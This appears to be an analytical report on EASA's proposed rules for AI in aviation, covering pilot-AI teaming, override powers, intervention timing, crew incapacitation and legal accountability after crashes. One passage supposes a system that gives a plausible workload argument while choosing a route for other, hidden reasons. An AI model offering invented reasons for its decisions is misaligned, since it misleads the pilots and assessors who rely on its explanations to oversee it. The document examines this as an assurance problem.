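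Agreement between the pilot and the system would be a poor measure of success. Imagine 100 such questions, of which the pilot answers 90 correctly and the system 95. Both are right on 87, only the pilot on three, only the system on eight, and both are wrong on two. The most informative cases are the 11 in which only one is right. The system should alert the pilot in eight of them and accept a correction in the other three. If the system copied the pilot's answers, agreement would rise to 100%, but the system's accuracy would fall to 90%. A useful test therefore has to measure accuracy and how the system handles disagreements, as well as agreement.

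An assessor could test negotiation in a similar way, using scenarios prepared in advance, without having to decide whether the system understands the conversation. In some scenarios, the system's plan would be better than the pilot's, and the system should propose it. In others, the pilot would have a good reason that the system could not have detected, such as a message from the cabin crew, and the system should give way once the pilot explains. In the rest, the two plans would be equally good, and the system should stay quiet.

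It is much harder to verify that the system's stated reasons are its real ones. EASA asks the applicant to ensure that explanations are valid (EXP-17), but gives no advice on how to show this. A system could choose a longer route because of a pattern in its training data and then produce a plausible argument about workload. Designers could reduce this risk by generating the argument from the same figures used to rank the plans, though that would be difficult if a large model both ranked the plans and produced the argument internally.

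Shared awareness and negotiation can be tested by observing how a system behaves in chosen scenarios, but success in those scenarios does not establish how it will perform in all others. EASA sets no numerical pass mark for any of the nine teaming objectives. It admits that teams of people and AI involve complexity that "we are not able to fully comprehend as of today".

### The objectives in the later drafts

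NPA 2025-07 also deals with human factors, but its legal form differs from the one EASA originally expected. In Issue 02, EASA planned a "Part-AI", the kind of name it gives to annexes to binding regulations. NPA 2025-07 instead contains detailed specifications, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, according to the title given in the Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

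In Halldale's article, the regulatory team at the training company CAE calls the proposed requirements high-level and independent of any particular technology. Such requirements would have little room for details like detecting stress in a pilot's voice. EASA could put those details in the accompanying material instead, and an applicant could then propose another way to comply.

EASA (2026) says in its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 that the draft builds on Issue 02, and mentions additions but no removals. Neither the announcement nor EASA's consultation page for the NPA lists the individual human-factors objectives, so a reader cannot tell from them whether EASA has kept, merged or dropped any of the nine on teaming. An applicant would have to compare the full texts and then wait for the final versions.

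### What the initial limits leave for collaboration

EASA also scales its objectives by criticality, which is largely separate from the AI level. Higher criticality can make an optional objective mandatory, or require the applicant to satisfy it "with independence", which generally means someone other than the developer checks the work.

The initial limits are slightly stricter for air traffic systems than for aircraft. EASA's table lists level C for airborne equipment in the same column as level 2 for air traffic software. For supervised learning, EASA will at first accept AI components with items at level C, but not those with items at software level 2.

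Proxima would probably exceed these limits. It replaces a second pilot in a large airliner, manages failures and can operate the landing gear. A serious error in some of these functions could contribute to an accident. A designer might try to lower the AI's assurance level by placing conventional software between it and the aircraft, for example to block gear extension at too high a speed. Aviation practice sometimes allows a lower assurance level for one item if an independent item protects against its errors, but EASA rules out such reductions for items within AI components.

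The limits on training methods are also a problem for a conversational co-pilot. Issue 02 covers supervised and unsupervised learning with models that do not change after approval. EASA includes generative AI based on large language models in the broader scope of its roadmap, but classes it with hybrid AI, which it left for later issues. The agency wrote detailed objectives for natural conversation before it had assurance guidance for the technology most likely to provide it. Issue 02 also left out reinforcement learning, which developers commonly use to train conversational models, though EASA has added it to Proposed Issue 03.

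A collaborating system is also harder to back up. EASA says that the higher the AI level, the more likely a system is to need additional protection, such as a monitor that disables the AI and hands its function to a conventional system. An autopilot could replace an AI that holds altitude, but no conventional system can replace one that negotiates and diagnoses. If a monitor disabled Proxima during the approach to Frankfurt, the pilot would have no co-pilot and a failed autopilot.

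Single-pilot airline flights, for which EASA designed Proxima, may also be a long way off. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR led a study of smaller crews for EASA. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* takes the study's final report as a clear sign that the concept is not ready, but the article presents the view of pilots' associations, which have campaigned against smaller crews.

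The first collaborating systems are therefore likely to have narrow allocation schemes and limited consequences if they fail. One might share routine radio work with a pilot in a two-person crew, or help a controller plan traffic well ahead of time. EASA's objectives are aimed at the more demanding task of helping people who are overloaded, facing a failure or about to make a bad decision. A system error could do the most harm in those same situations, so the initial limits exclude much of the work for which collaboration would be most valuable.

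## Who can override whom

EASA relies on the end user to override a Level 2 system when it makes an error, by stopping, reversing or replacing what the system has decided or done. How much protection this gives depends on when the user can intervene and whether the system then interferes.

### Four kinds of override

Suppose that an AI-based system in an airliner is about to descend from 6,000 to 4,000 feet, and the pilot disagrees. The pilot might be able to do any of four things:

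- veto the descent before it begins;
- interrupt it by levelling off on the way down;
- reverse it by climbing back to 6,000 feet;
- take the task back, so that the system no longer controls altitude.

A pilot can have one of these powers without the others. Interrupting the descent at 5,000 feet does not restore the lost 1,000 feet, and a system that still controls altitude might start down again a few seconds later. Neither Issue 02 nor Article 14 of the AI Act, which deals with human oversight, lists the four powers separately, but their wording gives roughly this picture:

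| Power | Cooperation (Level 2A) | Collaboration (Level 2B) | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | For every decision | Where procedures require validation | The overseer can disregard the output |
| Interrupt | For every action | For every action | The overseer can intervene or stop the system |
| Reverse | Implied by the general power to override | Implied by the general power to override | The overseer can reverse the output |
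| Take the task back | Through handovers that the designers built in | Through real-time reallocation | The overseer can decide not to use the system |

Issue 02 is clearest about interruption. However, EASA's rule says the user can intervene in every decision "and/or" action, so it is unclear whether being able to stop actions is enough. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that in one of EASA's use cases, apparently Boeing's auto-taxi system, the crew can override and disconnect the system at any time. Doing so would not take back a radio message already sent.

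The rules on vetoes come mostly from objective HF-04. If procedures require someone to validate a decision, the system must ask the end user for a cross-check. EASA bases this on the "two man rule" in cockpits and control rooms, where a second person checks certain decisions before anyone acts on them. The check catches errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. HF-04 is grouped with the objectives for Level 2B, but under the accompanying advice, a Level 2A system must give the user a chance to double-check or veto any decision. The most natural interpretation is that a cooperating system (Level 2A) must let the user veto any decision, while a collaborating system (Level 2B) has to ask only about decisions that procedures require someone to validate. On this interpretation, the pilot has fewer vetoes over the more capable system, which matches the user's partial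 authority at Level 2B.

A cross-check is useful only if the person has an independent basis for it. A pilot who knows about a thunderstorm only from the system's display can do little more than agree with the system's route around it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the AI Act's text as amended up to July 2026. It also requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. The article therefore covers people's ability to use an override as well as their formal power to do so. But these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act requires aviation rule-makers only to take the article into account.

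One clause of Article 14 does not fit an aircraft in flight. It describes a stop button, or something similar, that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". A taxiing aircraft can stop where it is, but in the air a safe state has to include someone or something that keeps flying, such as a pilot who is ready to take over or a conventional autopilot. If a system is controlling speed while the pilot steers by hand, switching it off immediately makes the pilot responsible for speed too, possibly at the worst moment.

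### Leaving the throttles alone

In EASA's descent example, the pilot leaves the throttles and airbrakes to the system but must be able to intervene in everything it does.

Two human pilots work under a similar arrangement. When the first officer is flying, the captain normally leaves the controls alone but can take over at any moment by saying "I have control." The captain keeps this authority even if they rarely use it. Similarly, the allocation pattern describes who normally does each task, but the pilot may override it when it stops working.

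Taking over from a machine can be more complicated than taking over from another pilot. When the captain takes control, the first officer lets go of everything. EASA's principles don't allow both team members to hold the same task at once, so an override should transfer the task. But throttles and airbrakes can be separate tasks, so taking over one may not transfer the other. Suppose a pilot worried about low speed pushes the throttles forward while the system keeps control of the airbrakes. The system detects that the aircraft is faster than its target and extends the airbrakes, which counteracts the pilot's added thrust.

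A safer design would transfer all the speed tasks together, announce the change, and wait for the pilot to hand them back. EASA's principles for allocating tasks do not go into this detail.

Collaboration can also make pilots slower to intervene. If the thrust looks wrong, the system may have failed, or it may be responding appropriately to something the pilot has missed. The second explanation is more plausible for a system that shares situational awareness with the pilot and can change strategy than for one that only holds a selected speed. A pilot who has learned to leave the system's tasks alone may therefore wait to see what happens.

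The pilot can override the AI system, but not the reverse. A collaborating system can present arguments against the pilot's decision, but the abilities Issue 02 lists for a Level 2 system do not include blocking the pilot.

### When there is too little time

An override only helps if the person completes it before the harm occurs. The condition is a simple sum:

time to detect + understand + decide + act + recover ≤ time until harm

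Recovery is the time the aircraft needs to respond. For illustration, suppose a system wrongly starts a descent of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. One pilot is watching the instruments, and another is busy on the radio.

| Step | Attentive pilot | Busy pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the descent | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Understand that it is wrong | 8 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Decide to take over | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
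| Act | 1 second | 1 second |
| Aircraft levels off | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Total | 22 seconds | 37 seconds |
| Height lost | 500 feet | 875 feet |

(The aircraft loses 25 feet in each second before the pilot acts, and about another 50 feet as it levels off.)

At 5,000 feet above the ground, both pilots have plenty of time to recover. At 600 feet, the attentive pilot levels off with 100 feet to spare. The busy pilot has the same right to override the system but hits the ground after 24 seconds, four seconds after noticing the descent. In a real aircraft, a terrain warning would probably help a pilot notice it sooner.

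Advance notice can help more than a faster reaction. If the system announces the descent 20 seconds before it starts, the attentive pilot can veto it with two seconds to spare and lose no height. The busy pilot is still too late to veto it, but takes control 13 seconds into the descent and loses about 375 feet instead of 875. This assumes that each pilot notices the announcement as quickly as they would have noticed the descent.

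Explanations cannot do much to speed up a pilot's understanding in an emergency. EASA wants users to receive information about short-term, tactical actions beforehand, but it sees no benefit in explaining them in real time when the situation is time-critical. The pilot then has to rely on "latent explainability", EASA's term for what users learned in training about how the system works. That is sensible because reading takes time, but a learned model could fail in a way that the pilot's training did not cover.

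HF-04 calls for enough time to intervene, given the amount of information and how critical the action is, but sets no minimum. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. An assessor could make that question concrete by asking for a time budget, based on simulator measurements, for each type of action the system takes without approval. The simulator trials would need to include long, uneventful flights, because people who monitor reliable automation often notice its failures late.

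### Conventional systems that overrule people

Aircraft already carry systems that limit or overrule their pilots. None of those described here is a certified Level 2 AI system, but they offer a practical test of letting humans override AI and not the reverse.

Flight-envelope protection keeps an aircraft within set limits, such as those on bank angle and structural load. In normal operation, an Airbus with electronic flight controls will not bank beyond 67 degrees, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. Boeing's 777 makes the controls heavier instead, and a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed the limit. The Airbus design lets a frightened pilot pull back fully to avoid a mountain without stalling the aircraft. The Boeing design leaves the final choice to the pilot, who might have a good reason to exceed a limit.

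A hard limit is only as reliable as the data it uses. In October 2008, a flight control computer on a Qantas Airbus A330 off Western Australia pushed the nose down because it received false readings of the airflow angle. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first the aircraft did not seem to respond. More than 100 people were injured.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, illustrate the difference between interrupting a system and taking a task back. A function called MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, and on both flights it was responding to false readings from a faulty sensor. The pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switch. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the crew countered it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed. Two cutout switches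 would have stopped it from restarting, but Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was so fast and so far out of trim that they could not turn the manual trim wheel.

Automatic ground-collision avoidance takes control from the pilot, though a conscious pilot can override it. The US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014. The system compares the jet's path with a map of the terrain and, when almost no time is left to avoid a crash, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Engineers set the trigger this late because an alert pilot would normally have reacted by then. In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the jet out of its dive while the student's instructor shouted over the radio to recover.

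On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft were converging at about 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on the two aircraft, which coordinate with each other, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew now had opposite instructions from a person and a machine. They followed the controller's, and because the Boeing's crew followed their system's, both planes descended. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the systems' first instructions, and all 71 people on board died.

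The German investigators found that the controller had noticed the conflict too late, and that the Tupolev's crew had kept descending against the machine's command to climb. They also criticised the rules of the time as incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller did not know what the machines had commanded, and there was no time to resolve the disagreement by radio. International rules now state more clearly that the machine's command takes priority, though pilots can still physically disregard it. The right to override a machine therefore needs a rule, agreed beforehand, about when not to use it.

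Some designs now fly the avoidance manoeuvre automatically. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, assume that airliners approved for long periods with one pilot at the controls would do this whenever the autopilot is on, while the pilot only monitors. They warn that an unexpected manoeuvre could surprise a lone pilot and interrupt other tasks.

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for smaller aircraft, can choose an airport, broadcast radio messages and land without a pilot's help. It was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when it landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the two pilots on board were conscious and had put on oxygen masks after the cabin lost pressure. The system had engaged automatically, and they decided to leave it on because of the cloud, ice and mountains around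 them. The system's automatic radio calls and early reports had wrongly described an incapacitated pilot.

According to the operator, the pilots also considered that they could take back control of the whole flight or none of it. A crew that wanted to handle only the radio would have had to take over everything else too. A similar system that used machine learning would probably have an AI level above 2, even on a flight like this one, because it could also land when nobody on board was able to intervene.

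These cases suggest that a machine should sometimes override a person, at least briefly, when the danger is well defined and the person is too slow or has worse information. They give much less support for letting a learned system overrule a captain on where to divert. Engineers can define a collision with the ground, but the best airport for a sick passenger depends on facts the system may not have. The Qantas and 737 MAX cases also show that a machine can act decisively on an error about something simple.

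### A pilot who is asleep or incapacitated

An override also needs a person who is awake and well. In work for EASA, NLR and its German counterpart, DLR, studied two ways of flying airliners with fewer pilots at the controls. In the first, extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots are on board, but one flies alone during part of the cruise while the other rests. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) deals separately with the second, single-pilot operations.

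For the extended operations, Rutten and colleagues compared flying alone with normal two-pilot flying in situations ranging from routine radio calls to fires and engine failures. They drew on earlier research, interviews, a large survey of pilots, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, where the solo period lasted up to 150 minutes.

The researchers' findings suggest that, in several cases, a resting pilot may need more time to respond than an emergency allows. After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A resting pilot would have to wake up, realise what was happening and put on a mask in that time. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, and the researchers say that the pilot should not take control or help with decisions immediately after waking. If the resting pilot is the captain,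 who has final authority over the aircraft, he or she may be unfit to exercise that authority for half an hour. Pilots in the simulator thought it unrealistic to expect a captain to stand aside for a fixed period during an emergency.

The pilot at the controls may not be fully alert either. In one of the experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. A second pilot would normally notice a problem. In an older study of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect it, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. A co-pilot can notice sweating or illogical inputs and ask a question, whereas an eyelid-tracking camera may have trouble with sunglasses. Cabin crew could look in every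 15 minutes, but that might be too late, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

Incapacitation is also the hardest case for a rule that lets the pilot override the system but not the reverse. Rutten and colleagues say that the design must prevent an incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls. To do that by itself, a system would have to ignore the person entitled to override it, based on its own assessment of that person's health. It could lock out a healthy pilot by mistake, or fail to detect an incapacitated one and keep responding to someone who had collapsed on the controls.

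In the same study, a pilot flying alone during a simulated medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the error came to light only after the second pilot returned and the two worked through the decision together. The researchers think that machines could check some predictable tasks but not, with current technology, all tasks and decisions. A system that met HF-04 would not replace the second pilot's check, because under HF-04 the person checks the machine. A lone pilot needs the machine to check the person, which is closer to what EASA asks for when it says a collaborating system has to detect a user's poor decisions.

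Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that extended minimum-crew operations are as safe as normal ones. They named incapacitation detection, cross-checking and sleep inertia as the main problems. AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reported that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

The study found that evidence was missing, which supports caution about the systems now available but does not establish that no future system could do a second pilot's job. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, and the experiment on waking pilots had few participants. The experiment found no difference in how crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. IFALPA, the pilots'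 federation, goes further than the study and argues that automation cannot make up for a missing second pilot without compromising safety.

### Override at Level 3A

At Level 3A, the end user can override only selected decisions and actions, and only after an alert. The user no longer has a general veto, because the system acts without waiting for the user, who is not following each decision. The user may still be able to take a task back if the applicant has planned the operation that way.

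A user who waits for an alert may also need more time to respond, because someone who has not been watching closely may have to work out the situation from scratch. Suppose a supervisor of several drones needs 40 seconds to deal with each alert, and two drones send alerts at the same moment, each 60 seconds from a collision. The supervisor saves the first drone with 20 seconds to spare but resolves the other alert 20 seconds too late. The number of aircraft per supervisor therefore affects whether the override works, even if the software and controls stay the same.

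*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two forms of Level 3 oversight developed in proposed Issue 03. In remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system oversees operations by imitating a watchful human. According to the summary, EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14.

Remote oversight can fit Article 14 if the alerts are reliable and leave people enough time to respond. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with the article, which requires that "natural persons" can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The oversight measures can vary with the system's autonomy and context, and developers can build some of them into the system, but they are meant to help people oversee it. Replacing the human overseer entirely with a machine would therefore require either a person overseeing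 that machine or a looser requirement in the aviation rules.

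## Who is accountable when the machine decides

EASA writes in Issue 02 that although Level 2 systems get some authority, the end user "consistently remains accountable for the operations". The agency therefore considers accountability at Levels 1 and 2 "unaffected compared to current practices". It expects to revisit the question for Level 3, where the system gets full authority.

### EASA's argument in steps

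EASA gives its reasons in a few lines. A fuller version of the argument would run like this:

1. The end user of a Level 1 or Level 2 system oversees it and can override its actions at any time.
2. A person with that oversight and that power is accountable for the operation.
3. Aviation already holds the same person accountable when conventional automation does the work.
4. Adding the AI system therefore leaves accountability where it was.

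On paper, the first premise holds for both cooperation (Level 2A) and collaboration (Level 2B), though the pilot's oversight is looser in collaboration. But in either, the pilot may have too little time or information to use the override.

The second premise needs more support than EASA gives it. Train passengers can pull the emergency brake, but nobody holds them accountable for the driver's speed. Pilots differ because they have accepted a role for which they are trained and paid, so their accountability comes at least as much from that role as from the override. The role and the control mostly go together in cooperation, but in collaboration the pilot keeps the whole role while giving up part of the control.

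The third premise is true of the operating rules. But current practice developed around machines that do what engineers specified in each mode, whereas a collaborating system may choose a new strategy during flight.

EASA reopens the question of accountability at Level 3 because of the "transfer of authority" to the system, but this reasoning also creates a problem for its conclusion, since Level 2B already transfers some authority. If a full transfer calls for a new look at accountability, a partial transfer would seem to call for at least some review. EASA could reasonably reply that the amount of authority matters less than whether a person can take it back, but then its whole argument depends on how well the override works.

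### Four kinds of accountability

Being accountable means having to answer for an outcome, and people can have to answer in several ways.

| Kind | Who asks | What usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational responsibility | The aviation authority | Who held the role, such as captain or airline |
| Civil liability | Injured people, their families and insurers | The loss, plus a fault or a defect (some claims need neither) |
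| Criminal liability | A prosecutor | Negligence or worse, and a causal link, both to a high standard of proof |
| Professional blame | Employers, colleagues and the public | Whether the person did what someone with that training should have done |

After the same event, a captain may be responsible under the operating rules and lose their job, yet owe no money and face no charges. EASA's claim is most plausible for operational responsibility. It fits civil and criminal liability less well, because airlines and manufacturers have long faced both too.

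### Command, operators and just culture

The European rules of the air, Regulation (EU) No 923/2012, make the pilot-in-command responsible for the operation of the aircraft "whether manipulating the controls or not" and give that pilot final authority over it. The phrase covers a captain whose first officer is flying, and would also cover one whose AI system is managing the speed. Section 91.3 of the US federal aviation regulations makes the pilot-in-command "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. Neither rule makes the captain's responsibility depend on how good an override is.

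EASA's conclusion therefore holds for a captain's operational responsibility at both Levels 2A and 2B, though because of the captain's command rather than oversight. The same reasoning would apply even to a Level 3 aircraft if the law named a commander for it. That person would be formally responsible, even if he or she could do little about a particular decision.

Organisations also have duties. The EU's air operations regulation, No 965/2012, makes the airline responsible for how it operates its aircraft. The airline must keep operational control of its flights, train its crews and appoint an accountable manager. An air traffic controller doesn't have a captain's final authority over an aircraft, so the idea of command is less useful for deciding who is accountable in a control centre. Under Regulation (EU) 2017/373, a provider of air traffic services must assess the safety of a change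 to its technical systems before introducing it, so a provider that installs an AI tool has to make the case that the tool is safe.

Courts have held managers above the controller responsible before. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic provider Skyguide of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision and acquitted four other employees.

Regulation (EU) No 376/2014, on reporting safety occurrences, defines a "just culture" as one in which front-line staff are not punished for acts and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Pilots and controllers must report certain occurrences, and employers may not use the reports against them except in cases such as wilful misconduct. These protections do not override national criminal law.

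Under this standard, an airline that has trained its pilots to leave the throttles to the system would find it hard to justify punishing a pilot who did so. It is less clear which actions are commensurate with training when a learned model fails in a way no instructor has seen. If pilots expect to be blamed for such failures, they may report fewer of them, and the airline would lose the information it needs to correct the training.

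### Blame for what a person could not control

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine the usual grounds for holding people responsible. People normally blame a manufacturer or operator who knew how a machine would behave and could control it. With a machine that learns, the programmer supplies a way of learning instead of a full set of rules, and the machine's later behaviour depends partly on what it has encountered. If nobody could foresee or control that behaviour, it seems unfair to blame anyone, and the machine cannot be held responsible either. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

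His argument applies most directly to systems that keep learning in service, which EASA's proposals would prohibit for safety-related uses. A frozen model gives its engineers more control, because they can test exactly what will fly. They may still miss a combination of inputs on which it fails.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can protect a technical system by absorbing the blame for a failure over which the operator had little control, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her cases include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447. A pilot collaborating with an AI system would be exposed to such blame, with final authority in law but only partial authority over what the system decides. Pilots' associations have a related fear that shared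 decisions will blur liability.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, both philosophers, proposed a standard for avoiding such outcomes in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and can recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

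Suppose a system slows an aircraft to save fuel while the pilot wants a larger margin above the stall (the loss of lift that comes with flying too slowly). The system isn't tracking the pilot's reasons, even if the pilot can reach a disconnect button. Tracing would fail if the designers assumed that the pilot would catch such an error and nobody had told the pilot it could happen. On this account, an override is therefore not enough for meaningful control. An outcome may also trace back to a designer or a manager instead of the end user.

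One of several replies to the idea of a gap is that captains already answer for the errors of first officers, whose minds they can neither control nor fully predict, and that they accept this when they accept command. The comparison is fair for answering for the flight but weaker for blame, because a captain can question a first officer, has had the same kind of training and has some sense of the mistakes a tired colleague makes.

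Another reply is that a person can foresee errors in general without being able to predict any one of them. Imagine a system that mismanages speed once in 200,000 descents, at an airline that makes 400 descents a day. The airline should expect the error about once every 500 days. Nobody can predict which flight it will affect, but managers who know the rate and use the system anyway cannot call the error unforeseeable. This seems the better reply, and it puts responsibility on the organisation that chose to use the system, more than on the pilot flying at the time.

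The law can also compensate victims without blaming anyone, but that doesn't satisfy people who want somebody to admit fault, as many families of those killed on Flight 447 did.

### How the courts divided Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings became inconsistent, probably because ice crystals had blocked the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. The autopilot disengaged and the aircraft stalled. A little over four minutes later it hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the crew reacted incorrectly and failed to correct the stall, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). They also found that the crew lacked thorough training for the situation and communicated poorly. The accident did not involve AI, but it began when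 automation returned control of a difficult aircraft to pilots who did not understand what was happening.

French judges have disagreed about who should answer for the crash of Air France Flight 447. Investigating judges dismissed the criminal case in 2019, but an appeal chamber sent it to trial in 2021. The trial court acquitted Airbus and Air France in April 2023. On 21 May 2026, the Paris court of appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

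Causation was a large part of the disagreement. The trial court had found some "imprudence" by the companies but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. The appeal judges decided that the companies' faults had contributed to it indirectly but with certainty. In its list of those faults, the Cour d’appel de Paris (2026) blamed Airbus for four things:

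- The cockpit display did not show a general message explaining the origin of the failure in its first seconds.
- Airbus had not introduced its stall recovery procedure before the accident, although experts thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- It kept the failure in the "major" category when a "hazardous" rating would have allowed the grounding of the aircraft.
- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew about the icing of the probes.

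Air France was at fault for training its crews inadequately for the situation and making poor use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court rejected the defence that the pilots' errors alone had caused the accident and so broken the causal chain.

DW quotes the court as finding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This is compatible with the investigators' account of the crew, because investigators look for everything that could prevent another accident, while a criminal court decides whether the accused committed an offence. The pilots had died and were not on trial. French law also makes it easier to convict a company than an individual when the link to a death is indirect, because ordinary negligence is enough to convict the company.

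The convictions are not final. Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicts prosecutors' submissions and the 2019 dismissal. SNPL, the French airline pilots' union, welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), calling it an essential step in recognising the responsibilities that led to the deaths.

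The case provides evidence both for and against Elish's argument. The court of appeal did not place all the blame on the crew, because it also examined the display, the procedures, the training and the flow of information. A court could examine the same things after an accident with a Level 2 system. But the result took almost seventeen years, and an earlier court had acquitted both companies.

A second French case is closer to EASA's descent example. Georgescu (2026) reports in *O companie aviatică din Europa găsită vinovată pentru omor din culpă* that on 28 September 2026 a Paris criminal court convicted the Spanish airline Swiftair of corporate manslaughter over a 2014 crash that killed 116 people on a flight it operated for Air Algérie. Investigators had concluded that ice probably blocked pressure sensors on the engines. Using the false readings, the autothrottle supplied too little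 thrust, and the crew did not react in time as the aircraft slowed and stalled.

### The new product liability rules

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, will soon make civil claims against manufacturers easier. It makes them liable for harm from defective products, including software, whether or not they were at fault. Its recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

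Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December, a date recently corrected forward by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). In late summer the law firm counted only three countries that had finished writing it into law, and France had taken only initial steps. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. An airline that fits an AI system to a ten-year-old aircraft might therefore operate under both regimes.

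Under the final text from the Council of the EU, a manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm. For an injured passenger, the pilot is a third party, so a slow reaction by the pilot would not reduce what the manufacturer owes. An injured pilot could receive less, because a court may reduce compensation when the victim is also at fault.

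A manufacturer must also allow for foreseeable human behaviour, including lapses of concentration by someone using machinery, and cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding warnings. This weakens the defence that pilots were told to monitor the system at all times.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but in some cases courts must presume the defect or the link. If proof is excessively difficult for technical reasons, a claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of technical complexity and add that the claimant need not explain the AI system's particular characteristics. A court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Such requirements can include a legal duty to log the product's operation. The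 manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

Some gaps remain. Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is close to a legal version of Matthias's problem, and a manufacturer could plausibly try this defence after a learned model fails in a strange way. Countries may exclude the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland intends to keep excluding it, while Germany mostly retains it. The right to compensation also normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, well before most airliners retire, although a substantial modification restarts the period.

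In 2025, the Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability, which would have gone further. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and centre-right members resisted. EU law does not currently make people or companies liable specifically because a machine made the decision.

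### A speed error on the descent

In the example descent, the pilot flies attitude and the system handles the throttles and airbrakes. The system misjudges the situation and leaves the engines at idle with the airbrakes out. Speed falls from 220 knots by two knots a second, and a warning sounds after 25 seconds, at 170 knots. The pilot pushes the nose down hard, and a passenger returning from the toilet falls and breaks an arm.

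In the cooperative version, the pilot selected 220 knots and the system had to hold that speed. In the collaborative version, the system could choose the speed itself, and it slowed the aircraft without the pilot's approval because it wrongly calculated that this would improve the descent.

| | Cooperation (Level 2A) | Collaboration (Level 2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating rules | The captain answers, and the airline for its own duties | The same |
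| Compensation for the passenger | The airline pays, and the manufacturer is liable if the system was defective | The same |
| Criminal case, if there is one | Easier to accuse the pilot, who failed to notice a departure from a speed the pilot had chosen | More attention to the design, the training and the division of tasks |
| Professional blame | The pilot had a figure to check the speed against | The pilot could reasonably have thought the slowing was deliberate |

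On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes the airline pay proven damages to a passenger injured in an accident on board, regardless of who or what made the mistake. The passenger does not have to show fault. The airline can avoid paying damages above 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies; the limit is very roughly €180,000) by proving that it was not negligent or that a third party alone was to blame. It can try to recover what it has paid from the manufacturer. The passenger could also sue the manufacturer of the aircraft or of the AI component directly under the product liability rules.

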